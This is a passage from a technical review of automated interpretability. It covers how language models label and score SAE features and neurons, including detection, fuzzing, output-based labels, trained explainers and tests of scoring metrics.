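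*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, measures interpretability with a form of detection. A language model writes a label for a feature from examples, then uses the label to predict which texts in a separate set activate the feature.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every text that activates the feature, but low precision because it also covers other uses of "stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall because it misses "won't stop".

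These two errors affect detection scores very differently. Suppose that in a collection of a million texts, 60 contain "don't stop", 40 contain "won't stop", and 900 contain "stop" in some other phrase. The table shows how three labels would do if the scorer always applied them correctly. Both detection tests use 100 active and 100 inactive texts. The inactive texts are random in one test and all contain "stop" in the other.

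| Label | Recall | Precision | Detection, random inactive texts | Detection, inactive texts with "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the inactive texts are chosen at random, the broad label scores as well as the correct one, although it is wrong about 90 percent of the texts it describes. A random text has less than one chance in 1,000 of containing an ordinary "stop", so the test almost never includes a text that the broad label gets wrong. The narrow label loses a fifth of its score because it misses "won't stop". Detection with random inactive texts therefore tests recall well but tests precision poorly when the feature is rare.

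EleutherAI acknowledged this bias and checked the labels' precision by having a language model write ten texts to fit each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the texts did not activate the feature. Either these labels left out necessary context, as the label "the word 'stop'" does, or the model wrote poor examples.

EleutherAI also proposed testing labels on texts that activate similar features. For the apostrophe feature active in "don't", these would include texts with "we'll". EleutherAI's early attempt did not properly account for features that are active together, so it still used random inactive texts for its main results.

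### Examples from across the activation range

Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed after each excerpt. They compared three ways of choosing the excerpts on more than 500 features. The table gives median scores. The embedding score is an AUC, so its chance level is also 0.5.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
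|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all active excerpts | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Labels written from examples across the whole activation range had slightly higher median scores on fuzzing and detection than labels written from top-activating examples. The two sets of labels differed more in what they covered. Labels from top-activating examples were more specific and better at rejecting inactive texts, but they became much less accurate as activations grew weaker. Labels from the whole range also became less accurate, but by a smaller amount.

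For one feature, the top-activating examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. This broader label had a detection score of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one. The feature probably responds to a string of letters, which was not clear from the strongest activations alone.

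Wider sampling made the label worse, however, for a feature that responds to descriptions of food, especially leftovers. The label written from only the top-activating examples scored 0.89 on detection. When the explainer also saw weaker examples, it missed the pattern and wrote a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54. Wider sampling gives the explainer more evidence of what a feature does, but that evidence can be harder to summarise in a sentence.

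EleutherAI notes that labels should score higher when the examples used to write them resemble those used to test them. That may be why weaker examples helped here but lowered scores in the GPT-2 study, which tested labels heavily on top-activating texts. If a label is written from and tested on only top-activating examples, the test won't show how well it describes texts that activate the feature less strongly.

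The choice of probing dataset also affected which features could receive a label. On 10 million tokens of web text, 15 percent of the 131,000 features in one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, never activated, and 30 percent activated no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figures were 1 and 15 percent. Labels for the features that did activate had similar median detection scores on the two datasets, 0.74 and 0.76. A feature could still have received different labels on the two datasets, which was the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT.

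### How well the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues compared the tests by scoring 800 labels with each. They also had people rate 81 labels on about 700 texts, using four options. The lowest meant that the label was unrelated to the text, and the highest meant that it described the active tokens. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the labels in the same order.

| Test | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings |
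|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens, while detection only requires finding the right texts. Agreement with simulation does not show that a test is sound, since simulation has the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues found in 2023. Fuzzing also matched human ratings better than simulation, at a fraction of the cost. But the raters judged how well a label fitted a text, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether the label also fits texts that don't activate the feature.

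Differences between a label's scores on these tests can show what is wrong with it. One label, for a feature active on phrases such as "is needed", described verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised the right verbs once they were marked, but the label was too vague for it to tell which sentences would activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The label was right about web addresses but did not specify which parts of an address activated the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

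Using a stronger explainer than Llama 70B made little difference. Median detection scores were 0.70 for labels from Llama 8B, 0.74 for Llama 70B, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.74 for a human. The human labels, which covered only 100 features, did better on simulation, with a median of 0.36 against 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 70B.

### Features compared with neurons

Paulo and colleagues then used the same procedure to label neurons. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so they counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 or 256 most active neurons on a token. The table gives median scores.

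| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 32 most active neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 256 most active neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 most active neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |

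Labels for Llama's neurons were barely better than random labels, while labels for its SAE features were correct about four times in five. This is much stronger evidence for features than Cunningham and colleagues had, because the comparison is with actual neurons, uses larger models and covers the whole activation range.

The test suits features better than neurons. An SAE's training makes each feature zero on most tokens, so "active" can simply mean nonzero for a feature, but for a neuron it depends on a chosen cut-off. The test also gives weak activations as much weight as strong ones. If a neuron's weak activations are varied but matter little to the model, its label will score poorly even if the label correctly describes the activations that matter.

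### Quartiles, a second model and harder negatives

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested labels more strictly. They trained SAEs on eight language models and labelled 100 random active features from each in three steps:

1. One language model reads up to ten top-activating excerpts and five from each quartile of the feature's non-zero activations. It writes a one-sentence label.
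2. A different language model reads the label and excerpts from other articles, and estimates how likely each excerpt is to activate the feature.
3. The program computes the AUC, here the probability that a random active excerpt receives a higher estimate than a random inactive one. The active excerpts come from all four quartiles.

They computed the AUC once with random excerpts on which the labelled feature was inactive, and once with harder inactive excerpts, on which a feature with a similar direction was active. They also swapped the two models' roles to see whether the results depended on which one wrote the labels. The table shows the published scores averaged over the eight models.

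| Explainer | Judge | AUC, random inactive excerpts | AUC, harder inactive excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral Small 24B | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The labels' advantage over chance fell by more than a third on the harder excerpts when Qwen wrote the labels, and by about 30 percent when Mistral did. Many labels evidently described something that several related features share, as the label "apostrophes" would. Tests with random inactive texts, including those of Paulo and colleagues, would have missed much of this problem.

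Delisle and Tan also labelled the 100 features in each SAE whose removal most harmed the model's predictions. In several models, these features had the worst labels. In GPT-2, their labels scored 0.47 with Qwen as explainer and 0.67 with Mistral, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for random features.

Of the 50 most important features in a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder (SAE), 47 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. The cause of this difference is a single direction that accounts for about 97 percent of the variation in the activations of GPT-2's middle layer. A group of features can combine to reconstruct this direction in many equally good ways, so each training run divides it up differently.

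Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back afterwards, which raised the important features' scores to 0.73 and 0.72. On the harder excerpts, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with Qwen as explainer but fell from 0.63 to 0.62 with Mistral. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the direction lowered the scores of important features on both kinds of excerpt.

These SAEs were fairly small, and the labelling used only one for each model. Even so, the mismatch between training runs means that SAE labels can depend on a researcher's choice of training run as well as probing dataset. The dataset affects which label a unit receives, while the training run affects which units there are to label.

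### The renewed case for neurons

Neurons are part of the model itself, so training another sparse autoencoder on its activations does not change them. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

Cammarata re-examined the early image network whose last layer had seemed full of arbitrary mixtures. Later improvements to the network's design made 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. Cammarata concludes that design flaws, not superposition, had caused the mixtures.

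Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic behaviour to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These inputs look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the neuron's history. Another neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The label "the Titanic" would not cover the weaker responses, but they are related to the stronger ones, unlike a neuron's responses to cat faces and cars.

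In the audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons had one main function, but Cammarata says that OpenAI's 2023 project found only about 1.7 percent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tests.

Tigges and colleagues ran a test closer to those used for SAE features. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote labels from the results. A judge that read the labels could tell texts that activated a neuron from random texts with 95 percent accuracy. This is far above the scores of 0.53 to 0.62 that Paulo and colleagues found for neurons, but the model was newer and the explainer could run experiments. Because the inactive texts were random, a label as broad as "the word 'stop'" could also have done well.

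Tigges and colleagues also replaced neurons' strong activations with ones simulated from the labels. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by switching the neurons off. They found that labels are most precise for a neuron's strongest activations, and argue that the model also depends most on these. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each token increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

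Tigges and colleagues measured this in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding the share of neurons each had to keep for its error to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, compared with 7.8 percent in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied. The number of neurons needed for each token still rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have many more neurons. Labelling only the strongest activations would leave out more of what the predictions depend on in these models than in the one Tigges and colleagues studied.

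SAE features may not have an advantage in this respect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features. They used neurons to trace circuits, the groups of connected units behind a particular model behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap interpret each neuron by what it adds to the model's output. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text without any training. This generally worked better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

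These results weaken the claim that neurons are hard to label, at least for strong activations in recent models. They do not show that one short label can cover everything that activates a neuron. For example, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. A label for its inputs would have to mention two unrelated subjects. The word "John" describes what the neuron contributes in both cases, but its automatic label did not include that word.

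## Labels from outputs, weights and trained explainers

For most of the language-model labels described so far, a program collects texts that activate a unit, and an explainer writes down what the texts share. Such a label can miss the unit's effect on the model's output, as OpenAI warned in 2023. From 2024, researchers tried other sources of labels, including a unit's effect on the output, the model's weights, and explainers trained for the task.

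### Labels from a feature's effect on the output

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label a feature by the tokens it makes more or less likely.

VocabProj needs only the model's weights. In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector by its unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every possible next token. VocabProj puts the feature's own direction v through this step:

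w = W · LayerNorm(v),

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores in w and the 50 with the lowest.

TokenChange measures a feature's effect on the output while the model runs. The model processes 32 random excerpts of 32 tokens each, first normally and then with the feature's activation fixed at a high value. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the tokens whose scores changed most on average. Both methods need far less compute than running a large corpus through the model to find the texts that activate a feature most.

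The companion blog post, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", and promotes tokens such as "week", "day" and "year". The words and tokens together suggest that the feature responds to events and promotes words about their timing, as in "election year". The label from its top-activating texts, "References to political events and milestones", leaves out time.

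Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each label two tests:

- **Input test.** Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.
- **Output test.** The model continues prompts such as "I think" with the feature's activation fixed at high values, and then does the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini reads the label and picks the set of texts that matches it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

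The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the output test.

| Source of the label | Gemma 2, residual stream features | Gemma 2, feed-forward features | Llama 3.1, residual stream features | Llama 3.1 Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 56.6, 49.2 | 50.4, 35.1 | 30.3, 71.8 | 85.6, 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1, 56.5 | 20.9, 37.2 | 18.2, 64.2 | 71.2, 45.8 |
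| TokenChange | 44.7, 54.9 | 22.3, 40.3 | 21.4, 72.0 | 74.0, 43.8 |
| One label from all three kinds of evidence | 66.6, 64.9 | 55.7, 48.7 | 36.0, 71.2 | 86.2, 41.8 |
| The three labels joined together | 57.7, 66.9 | 31.6, 49.9 | 28.5, 75.4 | 84.9, 44.6 |

Of the single sources, top-activating texts gave the best labels on the input test for every kind of unit. Output-based labels generally did better on the output test, except for Llama's SAE features, where VocabProj did worse than top-activating texts and TokenChange did about the same. Combining the evidence helped most in Gemma, where a single label written from all three sources beat the labels from each source alone on both tests.

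Pass rates on the input test are not comparable between neurons and SAE features. An uninformative label for a neuron would pass about half the time, because one set of sentences nearly always has a higher average activation than the other. An SAE feature may be inactive on all ten sentences, and its label then fails because both averages are zero. The neurons' 85.6 percent is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the features' 30 to 57 percent.

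Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels from top-activating texts with labels from VocabProj for 100 Gemma features. All of these labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 percent of features. For 23 percent, VocabProj's label was more general, and for another 23 percent, the labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature. For the remaining 13 percent, the labels had no clear relation.

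Output-based labels can also reduce dependence on the probing dataset. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29 percent of features never activated on the dataset, so they had no top-activating texts from which to write a label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of these features and tested each one with 1,600 prompts built from its output-based labels and tokens. In the sample, 62 percent of the residual stream features and 9 percent of the feed-forward ones activated on at least one prompt. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token, and 12 percent were sentences written from the labels. The experiment shows that many features that seemed dead could be activated, but it is weak evidence that their labels were right.

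Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary. They may work poorly for a feature that tracks position in a text, for example, because no token describes what it does. The output test is also noisy, and the labels are sensitive to the wording of the explainer's prompt.

### Reading a feature from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, label features from weights, without a probing dataset or an explainer. In the SAEs they study, each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They compare the encoder vector with the model's vectors for input tokens, and put the decoder vector through the unembedding step, as VocabProj does. Each comparison scores every token, and the ten highest-scoring tokens describe the feature.

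One feature in Gemma 2 9B has a list that includes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". Another has "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". Many other lists have no common theme, so Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" only if it passes three tests:

1. Its top ten tokens have similar spellings.
2. The model's vectors for these tokens point in similar directions.
3. The scores of its top 100 tokens are concentrated on a few of them.

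They set each output-side cut-off at the median for the layer two thirds of the way through the model, and used the same cut-offs in all other layers. On average, 24.0 percent of features passed all three tests in Gemma 2 2B, and 25.6 percent in Gemma 2 9B.

These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs, which are set so that half the features in the chosen layer pass each test. The share of that layer passing all three would be an eighth if the measures were unrelated and half if they ranked the features identically. The result does not show that three quarters of features lack a describable function.

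The differences between layers are more informative because they changed little when Liu and Deng moved the output-side cut-offs between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In Gemma, semantic features were most common in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output-side share rose from near zero in the early layers to over 50 percent in the last, while the input-side share started high and became negligible after the first third of the model. Llama's early features seem to recognise tokens, and its late features seem to predict them. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to the fact that Gemma uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens, while Llama uses two.

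To check these descriptions, they switched off each semantic feature on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the score of the feature's top token. The change was larger than for a comparable non-semantic feature in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. This is partly expected, because the method selects features whose directions point towards particular tokens, but later layers could have cancelled the effect. The check did not cover weaker activations.

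Some features also have a role that no list of tokens would reveal. Attention is the mechanism by which a model, at each position in a text, draws on information from other positions. Liu and Deng multiplied the features' decoder vectors by the next layer's attention weights to predict how strongly a position where feature i is active would attend to one where feature j is active:

s = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d.

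Here qᵢ is feature i's contribution to a position's query vector, kⱼ is feature j's contribution to a position's key vector, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Some features directed more than 95 percent of their predicted attention to ten other features. Removing such a feature changed the attention from its position more than removing a comparable feature did, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161 across tests. A label such as "freezing", or one based on the texts that activate the feature most, would not describe this role.

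### Images rebuilt with a feature turned up or down

In a vision model, a feature's effect can be made visible as a picture. MAIA edits a picture and measures the change in a unit's activation. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, do the reverse, editing the activation and looking at the change in the picture. They divide an image into patches and change the vision model's vector h for the patches where a feature is most active:

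h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw,

where z is the feature's activation and w its direction. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it above 1 amplifies it. A separate network then turns the edited vectors back into an image.

Rebuilding images with a feature turned up can separate properties that usually occur together. For one feature in a model of bird photographs, the most and least activating images suggested three possible meanings: pale tail feathers, the tail's pose, or a bird in flight. When the feature was turned up, the tail in the rebuilt images became whiter.

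To measure how much such images help, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar test images activated it more. They used 1,000 features in each of eight combinations of dataset and vision model. In a smaller experiment on 200 bird features, GPT-5.6-Terra first wrote a label based on the evidence, then answered using only that label. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with 50 expected from guessing. The first column is the average of the eight published results.

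| Evidence about the feature | Images shown directly, eight settings | Images shown directly, 200 bird features | Written label, same 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating images | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Top-activating and rebuilt images | 67.5 | 65.4 | 64.7 |
| Top-activating and least activating images | 71.7 | 69.4 | 67.3 |
| All three | 72.7 | 72.9 | 67.1 |

Adding rebuilt images to top-activating ones raised accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. In the eighth, ImageNet photographs with the vision model DINOv3, accuracy fell from 74.7 to 71.4 percent. Adding the least activating images, which need no editing or image decoder, helped more on average. Once these were included, adding rebuilt images no longer improved the written labels. Gu and colleagues suggest that a single short sentence cannot hold all the information in the pictures.

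When Gu and colleagues fed the rebuilt images back into the vision model, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time. In the other cases, an explainer could label a side effect of the editing instead of the feature.

### Several labels for one unit

A single sentence is a particularly poor fit for a polysemantic unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each unit five labels instead:

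1. The program divides the top 1 percent of a unit's activations on a web corpus into 1,000 narrow ranges and takes one excerpt from each.
2. A text-embedding model turns the excerpts into vectors, and K-means sorts them into five groups.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes a label for each group from the 20 excerpts with the highest average activation.

OpenAI listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL's last layer as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. PRISM also estimates how polysemantic a unit is with a second score, the average similarity between the unit's five labels.

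PRISM tests labels with a text version of CoSy, which compares a unit's activations on texts written to match the label with its activations on ordinary texts. The table shows the AUC for GPT-2 XL neurons. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Labels | Best of the five labels | Average of the five labels |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written from random sentences | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 |

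PRISM's score of 0.85 for the best of five labels overstates its success, because the best of five scores well above chance even when all five belong to other neurons. The five labels average 0.65, so they contain real information, but many of them must fit their neuron poorly.

PRISM sorts a unit's excerpts into a fixed number of groups, so a unit with one meaning still gets five labels, which should be similar. Grouping texts by their overall content can also make a simple unit look polysemantic. If a neuron responded only to the word "the", its excerpts might fall into groups about sport, cooking and politics, and the explainer could name those topics. PRISM samples more widely than methods that use a few dozen top-activating examples, but its labels are still based only on the top 1 percent of activations.

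### Training the explainer and the simulator

The explainers described so far were general-purpose language models working from a prompt. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, instead trained an explainer and a simulator for the task. They used these to label all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate labels for positive and negative activations.

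Their method relies on writing many labels and keeping the best. For one neuron, an untrained explainer's five attempts included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. Choi and colleagues trained their models on such attempts:

1. GPT-4o mini writes candidate labels from 10 to 20 of a neuron's top-activating excerpts.
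2. Llama 3.1 8B learns to be the simulator. It reads a candidate label and an excerpt, and its training target is the neuron's true activation on each token. A second round of training uses only the best candidates.
3. For 2,000 random neurons, the simulator picks the best of 50 candidates, and GPT-4o mini learns to write these winning labels.
4. The trained GPT-4o mini writes 25 labels for every neuron, and the simulator picks the best.

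The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. After training, the explainer's best label out of 50 scored as well as the untrained explainer's best out of about 150. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the best labels for another 8,000 neurons scored slightly higher.

For comparison, one of the researchers labelled 100 neurons by hand and could revise each label after seeing its score. The table gives average simulation scores on new excerpts.

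| Simulator | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with a prompt | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automatic labels had two advantages. The program chose from 25 attempts per neuron, while the person averaged three, and the trained simulator had learned from automatic labels. Automatic labels still scored higher with the untrained simulator, but by a smaller margin. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator might learn connections between wording and activations that people would not recognise, and so give higher scores to labels that are less useful to a reader.

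The training labels came from top-activating examples. The simulator scored each label on 20 top-activating excerpts and only 5 random ones, whereas OpenAI's GPT-2 study used equal numbers of each. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels do not represent a neuron's full behaviour, and report "bible" neurons that were also active on texts unrelated to the Bible. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the Transluce labels, 89.8 percent passed the input test, more than for any other method, but only 39 percent passed the output test.

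Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 38 percent of labels from the labelling program Delphi failed. Some were factually wrong, for example, and others described an input when the feature's role was in the output. They built an agent that tests its hypotheses with experiments and revises them, but its labels scored about the same as Delphi's. Either the agent's labels were no better, or the scoring method could not detect the improvement.

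### Translating vectors into text

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to label a feature from its direction alone, without seeing any text that activates it. The model reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation, and at one layer the program adds the feature's direction to the model's vectors for several tokens of the prompt:

h′ = h + αnv.

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the vectors, and α, usually 0.2, sets the strength. The later layers then produce a label. Training changes only these layers, so the part of the model where the SAE's directions have their meaning stays the same.

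The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Language models had written them from top-activating examples, and another language model kept only the labels that were specific and that the examples consistently supported. Meng and colleagues measured how often a judge found that new labels for features outside the training set agreed with the Neuronpedia labels. The table gives the percentages for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. The last column covers low-numbered features, which the SAE's own training had prioritised.

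| Labelled features in training | Labels passing the training filter | Labels passing a stricter filter | Stricter filter, low-numbered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

The untrained model could hardly do the task, but training on 1,500 examples greatly improved its performance. Smaller models and later layers gave worse results. With 12,000 training labels, agreement on the first test set was only 3.9 percent for a late layer of Gemma 3 1B. The trained 27B model also worked on a second SAE for the same layer, with 64.4 percent agreement, so a new SAE does not necessarily require new training.

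The model can also combine meanings. When Meng and colleagues added the direction for "love and enthusiasm" to the one for "coffee and its contexts", the model wrote "love of coffee".

Agreement with Neuronpedia does not show that a label is correct, and a label that improves on Neuronpedia's may count as a disagreement. For a feature whose most active token was always "forever", Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model wrote "forever", which fits the evidence better. The test features had also passed the filter, which removed features without a clear pattern in their top-activating examples. Meng and colleagues did not test whether the labels predict activations. Their method labels a feature without its top-activating examples, but the model learned from labels that depended on such examples.

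Related systems translate a model's activations on a particular text into words. Meng and colleagues cite several, including *LatentQA* and *Activation Oracles*. Unlike a feature label, which has to hold for every text that activates the feature, a translation only has to describe the model's state at one point in one text.

Meng and colleagues note that easier access to the meanings of features may help people audit models for safety, but also manipulate them more precisely. They warn that SAEVerbalizer may repeat errors in its training labels, so its descriptions need independent checks before anyone relies on them.

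## Tests of the scoring methods

Researchers who proposed a new way to label units often scored it in a new way too, so results from different papers are hard to compare. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested the scoring methods to find out whether a high score shows that a label is right.

### Nineteen studies in one notation

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues showed that most scores compare two lists of numbers. The activation vector a holds the unit's activation on every input in the probing dataset, and the concept vector c holds a number for how well the label fits each input. A score is then a function s(a, c). They call this framework NeuronEval and used it to write out the evaluations in 19 studies. The table shows six of them.

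| Study | Source of the concept vector | One entry for each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Crowd workers | Image | Recall |
| Bau and colleagues | Human outlines | Pixel | IoU |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-4's simulation | Token | Correlation, top-and-random sampling |
| Huang and colleagues | Generated texts and a model's judgements | Text | F1 |
| Oikarinen and Weng | SigLIP | Image | Correlation |
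| Kopf and colleagues | Prompts given to an image generator | Image | AUC, difference in mean activation |

In this notation, a crowd study and a GPT-4 simulation differ only in who or what fills in c, how finely they divide the inputs, which inputs they use, and which formula they apply. A researcher can change one of these choices and keep the others. The framework leaves out labels for a unit's effect on the output and MILAN's comparison with human descriptions. Oikarinen and colleagues consider that comparison unreliable because many units have no single correct description.

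### Labels made wrong on purpose

They then tested 18 formulas by damaging a good label. They began with a concept vector of 0s and 1s that described a unit well, and changed it at random in two ways:

- **Missing labels:** each 1 becomes a 0 with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
- **Extra labels:** random 0s become 1s until there are about twice as many 1s. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

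A useful score should fall in both tests. A formula passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 percent of units. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on units from hidden and output layers of vision and language models, and repeated them on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave almost the same results.

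The table below shows how often each score fell for the real units. Cosine similarity is correlation calculated without subtracting the means. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. AUC appears twice because it can measure either how well the label predicts activity or, as in INVERT and CoSy, how well activity predicts whether an input matches the label.

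| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result on units of known function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUC, label predicts activity | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
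| AUC, activity predicts label | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Only the first five passed. Recall never fell when the label became too broad, as in the example of the six animals. Balanced accuracy fell for only about half of the units. It is the average of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive inputs, which is what detection measures when it uses equal numbers of each.

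Most of the failures happen because units are rarely active. Suppose that a unit is active on a share f of inputs and its label fits exactly those inputs, so that every score is 1. The extra-labels test adds another share f of inputs on which the unit is inactive. IoU drops to 0.5 whatever the value of f. Correlation drops to

√((1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f))),

and the AUC for predicting activity drops to

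1 − f / (2(1 − f)).

For a unit that is active on a fifth of inputs, correlation falls to 0.61 and AUC to 0.88, so the error is visible in both scores. For a unit that is active on one input in 1,000, correlation falls to 0.71, but AUC only falls to 0.9995. The label is now wrong about half of the inputs it describes, but AUC barely falls because those inputs are a tiny fraction of all the inactive ones. This weakness matters most for SAE features, which are rarely active by design.

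Top-and-random sampling similarly makes a good formula less reliable, because its few random inputs seldom include any that the label wrongly covers. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 at random. Correlation detected extra labels for nearly every unit when calculated over all inputs, but for only 60 percent of units with this sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in GPT-4's highest-scoring labels.

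### Units whose function is known

A score that passes both tests penalises two kinds of error, but it may still pick the wrong label. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on units whose function they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. They scored every unit with every candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. They summarised the ranking as an AUPRC (last column of the table), which is 1 if every correct pair comes first and close to 0 for guessing.

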